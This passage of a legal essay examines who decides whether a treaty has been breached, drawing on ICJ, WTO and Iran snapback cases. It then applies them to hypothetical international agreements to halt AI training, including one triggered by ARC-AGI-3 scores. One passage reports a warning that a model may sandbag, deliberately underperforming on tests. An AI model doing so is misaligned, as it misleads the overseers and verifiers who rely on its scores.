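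The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) comes close to this last version. Under Article X, which resembles the INF Treaty's withdrawal clause, a party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state what the events are.

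North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the demands of nuclear inspectors. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether these events met its conditions for withdrawal, but the NPT provided no court to decide the question. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said that it needed only one more day. The parties have never formally agreed whether North Korea left. Article X let North Korea judge its own supreme interests, but did not specify whether a state could suspend its withdrawal and resume it ten years later.

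The ICJ relied on the difference between "necessary" and "considers necessary" in its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986. The United States had a friendship treaty with Nicaragua that did not prevent measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The judges contrasted this with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose security exception covers action that a party "considers necessary". Because the friendship treaty lacked the word "considers", the United States was not the sole judge of necessity, and the court assessed it too. The judges held that mining Nicaragua's ports could not have been necessary. They also rejected the trade embargo of May 1985. The United States had been criticising the same Nicaraguan policies for four years, and nothing showed how they had become a threat to its essential security by that month.

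In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the ICJ ruled on a treaty clause that included the word "considers". Djibouti wanted the French case file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found near Djibouti's capital in 1995. Under a 1986 convention, either country could refuse such help if it considered that helping would probably harm its security or other essential interests. France argued that it alone could decide this. The court agreed that the clause gave France "a very considerable discretion", but held that France still had to act in good faith and for a reason the convention allowed. A French investigating judge had refused because the file contained intelligence documents, and the court accepted that reason.

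France nevertheless broke the convention, because a separate article required it to give Djibouti reasons for a refusal and it gave none. The ICJ added that merely citing the clause would not have been enough. The duty to give reasons matters in a case like this because, without an explanation, an outsider has almost no way to find out whether the government acted in good faith.

A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) interpreted the GATT exception itself in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2016 Russia had restricted road and rail transit from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained, and Russia invoked the part of the exception that covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision at all, and the United States largely agreed. The panel disagreed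 because the word "considers" did not govern the whole exception.

| Element of the exception | Whose judgement counts | What the panel examined |
|---|---|---|
| A war or other emergency in international relations | The panel's | Whether there was in fact an armed conflict or a comparably grave crisis |
| Action taken "in time of" the emergency | The panel's | Whether the restrictions coincided with it |
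| Essential security interests | Russia's, in good faith | Whether Russia had described genuine security interests clearly enough |
| Necessity of the restrictions | Russia's, in good faith | Whether the restrictions could plausibly protect those interests |

The panel ruled for Russia. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014, and it asked for little detail about Russia's interests because the situation was so close to war. A government that cites a milder crisis has to explain more. The plausibility test is easy to meet, but the objective test for an emergency prevents a state from relabelling an ordinary trade dispute as a security matter.

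### Whaling permits

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ had to decide how much discretion a state has when it issues whaling permits to its own nationals. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Japan had used this power to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean during an international ban on commercial whaling. Australia sued over Japan's second Antarctic programme, which began in 2005 and aimed to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year.

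Japan argued that the whaling convention left decisions about research permits to the government issuing them. The convention lets that government set the number of whales and other conditions as it "thinks fit", but the International Court of Justice held that whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court examined whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims, not what Japanese officials sincerely intended.

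The International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted that Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research in a broad sense, but doubted that research explained its scale. Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods. It had not adequately justified its sample sizes, and its actual catches fell far short of them. In the first seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet it did not revise the aims that supposedly required 50 of each every year. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but published only modest scientific results. The court held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the research exception, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

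Judge Hisashi Owada argued in his dissent that the convention left this assessment mainly to the government issuing the permits. His objection has some force because judges are poorly qualified to design a whale survey. But the majority mostly compared Japan's conduct with Japan's own explanations, which does not require scientific training. Without this review, a state could have avoided the whaling ban by labelling its whaling as research.

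Japan could still limit future review. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, and that winter it began a new research programme in the Antarctic. It left the whaling convention in 2019.

### How the WTO bars unilateral findings

WTO members have moved the default in the other direction, away from the individual state. Under Article 23 of their Dispute Settlement Understanding, a member seeking redress for a breach of WTO rules must use the WTO's procedures. It may not determine for itself that a breach has occurred, and it may not retaliate without authorisation. Together with Article 22, this produces the following sequence:

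1. The complaining state asks for consultations. If these fail, normally after 60 days, it can obtain a panel that the other state cannot block.
2. The panel reports. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the report unless everyone present agrees to reject it, or unless one of the parties appeals.
3. If a breach is found, the losing state gets a reasonable time to comply. If the two states disagree about whether it has complied, a further panel decides.
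4. If it has not complied in time, the states try to agree on compensation. If they have no agreement 20 days after the deadline, the complaining state may ask for permission to suspend trade concessions.
5. The members must grant permission unless they all agree to refuse. If the losing state disputes the amount, arbitrators set it, and the complaining state must wait for their decision.

Under WTO rules, a state must get permission before it retaliates. The retaliation must be equivalent to the trade harm, and it ends when the losing state complies. The Air Services award did not require such permission or so exact a match. In a 1999 dispute over European banana imports, the United States demanded extra customs security on some $520 million of European trade before the arbitrators had decided how much retaliation to allow. They allowed $191.4 million. WTO judges later found that the United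 States had acted too early.

The International Law Commission's commentary, reprinted in *Countermeasures*, uses the WTO as its example of a treaty system that displaces the general law on countermeasures, because retaliation there requires authorisation and is a response to a "proven breach". Mexico tested this when it defended its tax on soft drinks, which it also defended before investment tribunals. At the WTO, it relied on a GATT exception for measures needed "to secure compliance" with laws, and argued that the tax would make the United States comply with NAFTA. The European Communities, a third party in the case, objected that this would allow countermeasures without any of the usual conditions. The panel held in 2005 that the exception concerned enforcement within a country, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld that conclusion in 2006.

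### Appeals to an empty Appellate Body

WTO members gave up their own judgement in return for rulings that a losing state could not block. Under the older GATT system, a single objection, even from the losing state, could stop a report from being adopted. The new system included the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven. But appointments to it needed the approval of every WTO member, and the United States, which accused the body of exceeding its powers, blocked new ones from 2017. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear a case, and its last member left in November 2020.

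The WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, stays pending indefinitely. Without an adopted report, the complaining state cannot ask for permission to retaliate. In December 2022, for instance, panels rejected the American claim that global overcapacity in steel and aluminium amounted to an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed the following month, and the rulings have not become binding.

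The treaty still prohibits unilateral findings, so a state that wins before a panel can have no remedy and no right to create one. Some governments have looked for ways around this. When the United States imposed steel and aluminium tariffs in 2018, China and others responded with their own tariffs. They classified the American measures as safeguards, temporary protection against a surge of imports, to which other members can sometimes respond without a prior ruling. A panel rejected China's classification in 2023, and China, too, then appealed to the empty Appellate Body.

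A group that includes the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom has restored the original arrangement among its members by agreeing to send appeals to arbitrators, whose awards bind them. The United States has not joined, so this substitute is unavailable in many of the disputes where retaliation is most likely.

### When a special regime fails

*Of Planets and the Universe* (Simma and Pulkowski, 2006) considers whether a state in that position can fall back on ordinary countermeasures. It addresses the question for special regimes in general, meaning treaty systems with their own rules on who decides whether there has been a breach and what responses are allowed. Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, special rules displace the general ones only "to the extent that" they govern the matter. None of the treaties usually cited as closed systems explicitly says whether general law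 fills the gaps.

Many lawyers use a presumption to decide whether the general rules of international law apply alongside a treaty's own rules. Those who see international law as one system presume that the general rules apply unless the treaty clearly excludes them. The Air Services arbitrator Riphagen saw international law as a collection of separate regimes with no fixed hierarchy, and those who share this view tend to presume that a regime is closed to the general rules. Simma and Pulkowski reject both presumptions because each rests on an unstated value judgement. They argue that states which put an obligation in a special treaty have shown a particularly strong commitment to it, so one should interpret the obligation as enforceable. In their view, an injured state may therefore use the general rules, including countermeasures, if the treaty's own procedures fail.

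This argument is persuasive when a procedure has completely stopped working. It would be strange if an obligation became unenforceable because states had once taken special trouble to enforce it. But someone has to decide that the procedure has failed, and a government that dislikes its results has an obvious reason to say it has. The argument could therefore return states to judging their own cases, this time by deciding whether an institution still works.

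The European Union chose a fairly narrow test. Since 2021 its own law has allowed it to retaliate without WTO authorisation if it has won before a panel and the other side has appealed to the empty Appellate Body and refused interim arbitration. Outsiders can check each condition, and the panel, rather than the Union, decides whether the original breach occurred. Even so, Article 23 contains no exception for an empty Appellate Body, and the target of such retaliation could call it a new breach.

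### The trigger in the Iran nuclear deal

The governments that negotiated the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 wanted a response to cheating that would need no court and that no ally of Iran could veto. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, such as enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, and received relief from sanctions. The mechanism for reversing that relief, known as snapback, is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which endorsed the deal:

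1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. Within 30 days the Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

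Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Here, any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the continuation of relief, which *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) calls a reverse veto. The complaining state did not have to prove anything, and it could stop the process by telling the Council that the issue had been resolved. Its opinion therefore counted at both the start and the end of the 30 days.

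The word "believes" made the complaining state the judge of Iran's performance, but not of whether that state was still a participant or had taken the right steps before giving notice. Governments disputed these points in 2020 and again in 2025.

#### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would no longer participate in the deal, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the deal's limits. In August 2020 the United States still tried to trigger snapback. The text of the resolution gave this attempt some support, since it names the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and does not explain how a state might lose that status.

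Most of the Council rejected this reading. Djani (2020) wrote in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* that the United States could not use the mechanism because it had withdrawn from the deal, so its letter did not count as a notification. According to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), thirteen of the fifteen members sent letters opposing the American move, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic. Djani, who was the Council's president in August, said he could take no further action without consensus.

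The United States maintained on 19 September that the sanctions had returned automatically. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres wrote the same day that he could not proceed because of the uncertainty. The Biden administration reversed the American position in February 2021.

The majority probably had the better argument. A state that has publicly withdrawn from a deal can hardly claim the powers reserved for those still in it, and a list of names written in 2015 is weak evidence to the contrary. But no one with authority to decide the question did. The attempt failed because the president and the Secretary-General, whose legal views were not binding, declined to act on it.

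#### The European notice of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), which had never left the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire. The annex to their letter, *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), closely followed the resolution's wording. They wrote that each was acting "individually in our national capacity" as a participant, and that they believed Iran to be in significant non-performance.

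This time the Council's president introduced a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and it failed on 19 September. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline to April 2026. According to the European account, the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the notice from the start. A day after it arrived, Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) called it unlawful. Their most technical objection concerned the deal's dispute procedure. A complaint was supposed to go to a Joint Commission of the participants for 15 days, and then to foreign ministers, a three-member Advisory Board, or both, for another 15. The Commission then had five days to consider the Board's non-binding opinion. A dissatisfied state could notify the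 Security Council only after these steps.

In a policy paper, the UK government answered that the E3 had started this procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed it. Iran wrote in a letter that the E3 had no standing to start it and that Russia and China agreed. Sedehi reports that the Joint Commission never met to consider the complaint and that the later steps did not follow. He adds that the Europeans had once raised the same objection against Iran, when it cut back its commitments without completing the procedure.

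Both sides can find support in the texts. In the resolution, the Council only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. Under the deal, a state's notice must describe its "good-faith efforts" to exhaust them, which seems to require less than completing them. That wording favours the Europeans. But the whole procedure would have taken about 35 days if nobody extended it, and the Europeans had more than five years to complete it.

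The three governments also argued that the E3 had lost their rights because they had broken the deal themselves by going along with American sanctions and failing to deliver the promised trade. They quoted the ICJ's opinion on Namibia, in which the judges said that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Sedehi notes that the ICJ has been cautious about such "clean hands" arguments. It has refused to dismiss claims on that basis at an early stage, though it has not ruled out the argument later in a case. Accepting the objection here would also have made the mechanism useless when someone needed it, because almost every participant had a complaint about someone else's performance after 2018.

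Iran's last complaint was that the Europeans had not acted in good faith. On 9 September, during the 30 days, Iran signed an agreement in Cairo with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, and its foreign minister said that this met the European concerns. The Europeans continued regardless. The resolution entitled them to judge whether the agreement resolved the issue, so Iran would have had to show that they had not honestly considered the agreement.

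#### Sanctions that only some states recognise

Each side's view of what followed depends on whether it considers the August notice valid. Resolution 2231 and the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue were due to end on 18 October 2025 unless the old sanctions had already come back. In a Council meeting in March 2026, recorded in a United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said that snapback had been completed on 28 September 2025 and that six earlier resolutions were again in force. Russia maintained that the notice had been void and that Resolution 2231 had expired.

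The snapback procedure provided for disagreement about Iran's conduct, but neither the resolution nor the deal gave anyone the power to settle a disagreement about the notice itself. Under the ICJ's Statute, by contrast, if states disagree about whether the court has jurisdiction, the court decides.

The UN Secretariat again had to decide whether to treat the old resolutions as in force. It had held back in 2020, but in 2025 it restored the web page and sanctions list of the committee that oversees the measures. Russia demanded that it remove the announcement, arguing that the UN Charter forbids the Secretariat to take sides. The Congressional Research Service reports that the IAEA's governing board also treated the resolutions as in force in November 2025, when it asked for reports on how Iran was implementing them.

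Individual governments can enforce the sanctions if they consider them valid, but the UN sanctions committee needs Russian and Chinese cooperation because it decides by consensus. A single objection can prevent it from listing a company or even adopting an agenda. In September 2026 the committee was largely paralysed and had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The dispute had already blocked agreement on who would lead the Security Council's other committees that year, as The National reported in August in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

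Whether the veto applied determined which side won each vote. In June 2026, Russia and China tried to stop a meeting on the sanctions but lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. At that meeting, Liberia complained that the Council had let "competing legal interpretations" displace its collective responsibility, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. On 17 September, the members split exactly the same way over an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who were to monitor the sanctions. The proposal failed because the veto applied.

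The experts had never started work because their appointment needed consensus, which the Council could not reach in a year of trying, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). Their absence matters more because nobody can now check the facts behind the original complaint. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The last known stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

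After the veto, France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility was a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a body could publish evidence of violations, but Russia and China would still deny that any sanctions existed.

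## What follows for an agreement to halt AI training

Governments disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force, but they are arguing over a resolution they all accepted in 2015. States do not seem to have adopted anything comparable for AI, and no court appears to have applied *Lotus* or *Air Services* to it. The rules on breach and retaliation come from published rulings and legal work, but applying them to AI training requires inference, and lawyers could reasonably reach other conclusions.

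### Promises that do not bind states

As of December 2026, no treaty appears to oblige any state to stop training AI systems, either immediately or once some condition occurs. The most prominent recent commitment is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

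Even a much stricter accord of this kind would not be a treaty, because companies are not states. If one of the six companies broke its promise, China could not claim that the United States had breached a duty to China. The same is true of the commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made earlier in September, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

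National law would not fill the gap either. On 23 September, American lawmakers proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a government department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would bind companies in the United States if Congress passed it, but a later Congress could repeal it without breaking any promise to another country.

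Miotti (2026) calls for an outright prohibition of superintelligent AI in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In September, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call in *Statement* and asked for practical solutions. AI topped the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

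A leader's public statement can occasionally create a legal obligation by itself. In 1974 the ICJ held that statements by France's president and ministers had bound the country to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The judges required an intention to be bound, which a general call for everyone to slow down does not show. If Trump or Xi announced that his country would train no model above a certain size, other states could at least argue that the announcement was binding.

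### The clauses of a draft treaty

Campaigners and researchers have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much fuller, with fifteen articles and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

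Most of the draft calls for an immediate halt rather than a conditional one. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Some models that were already public in 2025 exceeded that limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and supervision, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP.

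Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expect numerical limits to prevent arguments over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The draft still contains one conditional halt. If a supervised run shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", an international Coalition Technical Body may order a pause. Two governments could read "worrisome" differently. The outcome then depends on an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The last column of the table follows from these voting rules.

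| Question | Who decides | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| May a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP start? | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | It may not start |
| Must a supervised run pause? | The technical body | Either country can veto the pause |
| Should inspectors enter a suspected site? | The Executive Council | No inspection |
| Has a party broken the agreement? | The Executive Council | Probably no finding |
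| May a party act against a suspected project? | That party, on "credible evidence" | It may act, and the Council reviews the action later |
| May a party withdraw? | That party | It may leave after 12 months |

The fourth row needs the word "probably" because the draft does not define a "proactive decision". A finding of breach seems to be one, and no clause stops the accused country from voting.

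A party with a complaint first notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The complaint can then go to the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it may order extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

The withdrawal clause uses the "supreme interests" wording of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but its terms for a departing state are far stricter. During the one-year notice period, the state must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips. After it leaves, the other parties may still take Protective Actions against it.

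### Training where no treaty applies

Without a treaty, the Lotus principle favours a state that wants to train AI, since no customary rule mentions AI training. The ICJ's remark in *Nicaragua* that states may have any armaments they have not agreed to limit supports the same conclusion for military systems. But this permission is weak, because rivals have no duty to help. Unless it has promised otherwise, a rival may refuse to sell the state chips or admit its researchers.

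The 1927 judgment also limits what a rival state may do, because its ban on exercising power in another state's territory applies to agents who enter a foreign data centre to copy or damage a model. A government that relied on *Lotus* to defend its own training could cite this ban against sabotage.

The duty to prevent harm could narrow the freedom to train, depending on the harm. Data centres that run on fossil fuels fall within the ICJ's climate opinion like any other source of emissions. Under *Corfu Channel*, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. That rule would also be relevant if a government knew that a company in its country was about to release a system that would attack other countries' networks.

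A general duty to prevent catastrophe from AI would go much further, and no court has recognised one. One argument for such a duty relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. If that principle is part of general international law, a government could not wait for proof that superintelligence is dangerous before acting. But states dispute the principle's legal status, and it does not specify which measures they must take.

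Even if the duty applied, it would require only due diligence. By analogy with the climate opinion, a government would have to study the risk, regulate developers and consult other states. It would have to halt training only if nothing less could reduce the risk to a reasonable level. What the government knows about the risk also matters. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the warnings of technology executives as a reason for urgent international legal work. Those warnings could also be evidence that the danger was foreseeable, since a government can hardly claim otherwise when its own leading companies have described it in public.

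### One model with two scores

Suppose State A and State B have a treaty in which each promises to stop training more capable models once any model "scores 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3". State B also promises to deliver AI chips to State A every month. The treaty names nobody to decide whether a model has reached the score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a real test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes figures from ARC Prize, which makes the test, showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on an adapted one in November 2026. Suppose OpenAI is in State A, which reads the treaty as referring to the standard setup and lets the company train a successor. State B reads the treaty as covering either setup, declares that the halt has begun and suspends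 the chips.

The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for an earlier model, which scored 62.7 and 99.9 percent in the two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both setups use the same model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses.

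State A has a respectable argument. If a treaty names a test, one would ordinarily take it to mean the test as its makers standardised it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard method by saying that leaving out company-specific settings makes comparisons fair. The official scores at that time used only that method, so if the states had signed their treaty then, State A could add that "scores" had only one official meaning.

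State B can argue that the treaty's purpose was to stop at a certain level of ability, and that a model has that ability if it solves every environment when it can remember its own reasoning. OpenAI has argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize's public results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent, without a separate figure for the standard setup.

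State B's reading seems to fit the treaty's purpose better, but it implies that the halt should have begun eleven weeks earlier, because the same table shows GPT-6 at 99.95 percent on 2 September. If State B said nothing then, State A can argue that its silence is evidence of how both governments understood the clause.

Under auto-interpretation, neither state's reading binds the other, but whether each act is lawful depends on which reading is correct. The table's application of the ILC Articles to the example is an inference.

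| Act | If the trigger had occurred | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| State A lets training continue | A breach, even if State A honestly read the treaty differently | Lawful |
| State B suspends chips it had promised | A lawful countermeasure, if it meets the other conditions | A breach, for which State B owes reparation |
| State B ends extra sales it had never promised | Lawful retorsion | Lawful retorsion |

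Both sides can rely on *Lake Lanoux*. State A, like France with its river works, could not settle the dispute just by announcing that 70.3 is less than 80. But it may keep training while the two governments argue, at the risk of being wrong.

State B takes the opposite risk. Under *Air Services*, it need not wait for a ruling before responding to a real breach, but it must first demand a halt, give notice and offer to negotiate. Suspending chip deliveries fits the alleged wrong fairly well, because the chips may be used in the disputed training. State B would be safer suspending only the chips meant for that training, and storing them instead of selling them elsewhere, so that deliveries can resume.

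If State B was wrong, State A may take countermeasures of its own. But State A would find it hard to justify announcing that it will ignore the halt even when a model plainly reaches 80 percent, because nobody could reverse that response and other countries besides State B would be exposed to the resulting model.

### Where air routes are a poor guide

In the Pan Am dispute, the governments could split the flying days, and money could have compensated for any remaining losses. But a training run that proceeds on half the days still finishes, only later. A court could then order the developer to delete the model, but copies may exist and the researchers will remember what they learned.

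States can deal with this in advance by promising to pause training during a dispute, as *Lake Lanoux* allows. Training would stop when a party filed a complaint and resume if nobody upheld it within, say, three weeks. A rival could abuse such a clause by complaining repeatedly, which is a good reason to keep the period short and make the complainant pay for unfounded delays.

#### Waiting for a breach

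Under the ICJ's reasoning in the Danube case, State B could not suspend its chip commitments merely because it expected State A's next model to pass 80 percent. It would have to wait for the actual breach. If the model is tested only after training, State B would gain the right to respond only once the dangerous model already existed.

A cap on computation partly solves this, since a run breaches the agreement when it passes the permitted amount, regardless of what the finished model can do. But the cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9 × 10^24 operations today would need only 10^24 in two years and would fit under their limit. They therefore also want to restrict research on better training methods, but such research is much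 harder to check than the number of chips.

#### Evidence that only one side holds

Everyone at Orly could see the Pan Am jet, but a training run takes place out of sight in a data centre. State B would have to rely on intelligence it might not want to show, as the United States did with the 9M729 missile. A public benchmark helps only if somebody runs it, and a developer could avoid triggering the 80 percent clause by never testing its best model, so the treaty would need to require testing.

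The score may also understate what the model can do. Mowshowitz warns users of Astra 6.2 about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A low score would then be weak evidence that the trigger had not occurred, even if both governments had watched the test.

Scher and colleagues address the shortage of evidence in their Article II, under which the parties assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. This presumption reverses the approach in *Lotus*, where France had to establish a restriction, but states are free to agree to it. The accuser does not have to prove what a developer intended, but must still prove that the run took place.

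#### Companies and other countries

Pan Am was also a private company, and French police could still send its aircraft back. A government may find it harder to notice and stop a company's AI training, especially if the company rents chips abroad. Under the general law of responsibility, a company's conduct does not automatically count as the state's. If the treaty between A and B provided only that "neither state shall train", State A could say that it had trained nothing. The 2025 draft closes this gap by requiring each party not to permit such training by anyone in its jurisdiction.

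A settlement between two parties to an AI halt could leave other countries at risk. The Pan Am dispute mainly affected two governments and their airlines, whereas the fear behind an AI halt is that one model could harm everyone. States A and B could settle their dispute by agreeing that only the standard setup counts, much as Washington and Moscow once agreed on a red box to tell two missiles apart, but this would not make the model any safer for State C. As a non-party, State C could not invoke the treaty and would have to rely on the uncertain duty to prevent harm.

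Joining might not give State C much more influence. Under the 2025 draft, amendments take effect for all parties once the Executive Council agrees, which at first requires the agreement of only the United States and China.

### When a treaty names someone to decide

A body that can rule quickly and bind both sides would replace most of the default, under which each state judges obligations for itself. State B would have to take the two scores to that body before withholding chips it owed. If the body could also order an immediate pause, State B would lose its best reason for protecting itself, as the Air Services arbitrators recognised for tribunals with similar powers. Each state would still have to judge its own conduct first, and could still end voluntary aid or use a withdrawal clause.

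The 2025 draft achieves this for most countries, but hardly at all between the United States and China, the two that matter most. If they agree, they can find a smaller party in breach. If the United States accuses China, the Council probably can't make a finding, and each government is left with its own view. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues say they hope the short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for rulings, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from taking measures it considers necessary for its security.

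The draft models its surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but gives a deadlock the opposite effect. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the draft, an inspection needs the consent of both council members, so either could refuse one at its own data centres.

The drafters chose the opposite default for supervised training runs, which cannot start without both countries' approval. They could extend that default to pauses and inspections. For instance, a technical panel's finding that the trigger had occurred could stand unless both governments rejected it. UN sanctions on Iran returned under a similar rule, and WTO members adopt reports under one too. Such a rule would give each country a reliable check on the other, but either might refuse to sign for that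 reason.

Appointments would also need a default rule. The Council chooses the head of the technical body, apparently by consensus, so one country could keep the post empty by blocking appointments, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. The treaty could provide that the current head stays in office until the Council agrees on a successor.

The two states in the example could avoid much of their dispute if their agreement named the version of the test, the setup, the permitted tools and the laboratory that runs it. A technical panel could then determine the score, and arbitrators could decide any remaining dispute over the wording. But no list of settings will cover every new method. ARC Prize, for example, was publishing scores from a second setup within six months of the test's launch.

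### Disabling a rival's project

Under the 2025 draft, a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project may sabotage it, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means. These Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. Other parties agree not to retaliate.

Countermeasures cannot involve force, so they cannot justify the military options. Scher and colleagues rely instead on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argue that the speed of the threat may require a state to act first. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and although some governments accept a right to respond before an attack begins, they still require that one be about to happen. A state that trains a model it believes it can control is not attacking anyone, even if it is being reckless.

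In the closest precedent, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 and said that it had acted in self-defence against a future weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The draft's commentary cites later operations, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Scher and colleagues offer their precedents as evidence that such measures are feasible, but the fact that states have taken them does not show that they were lawful.

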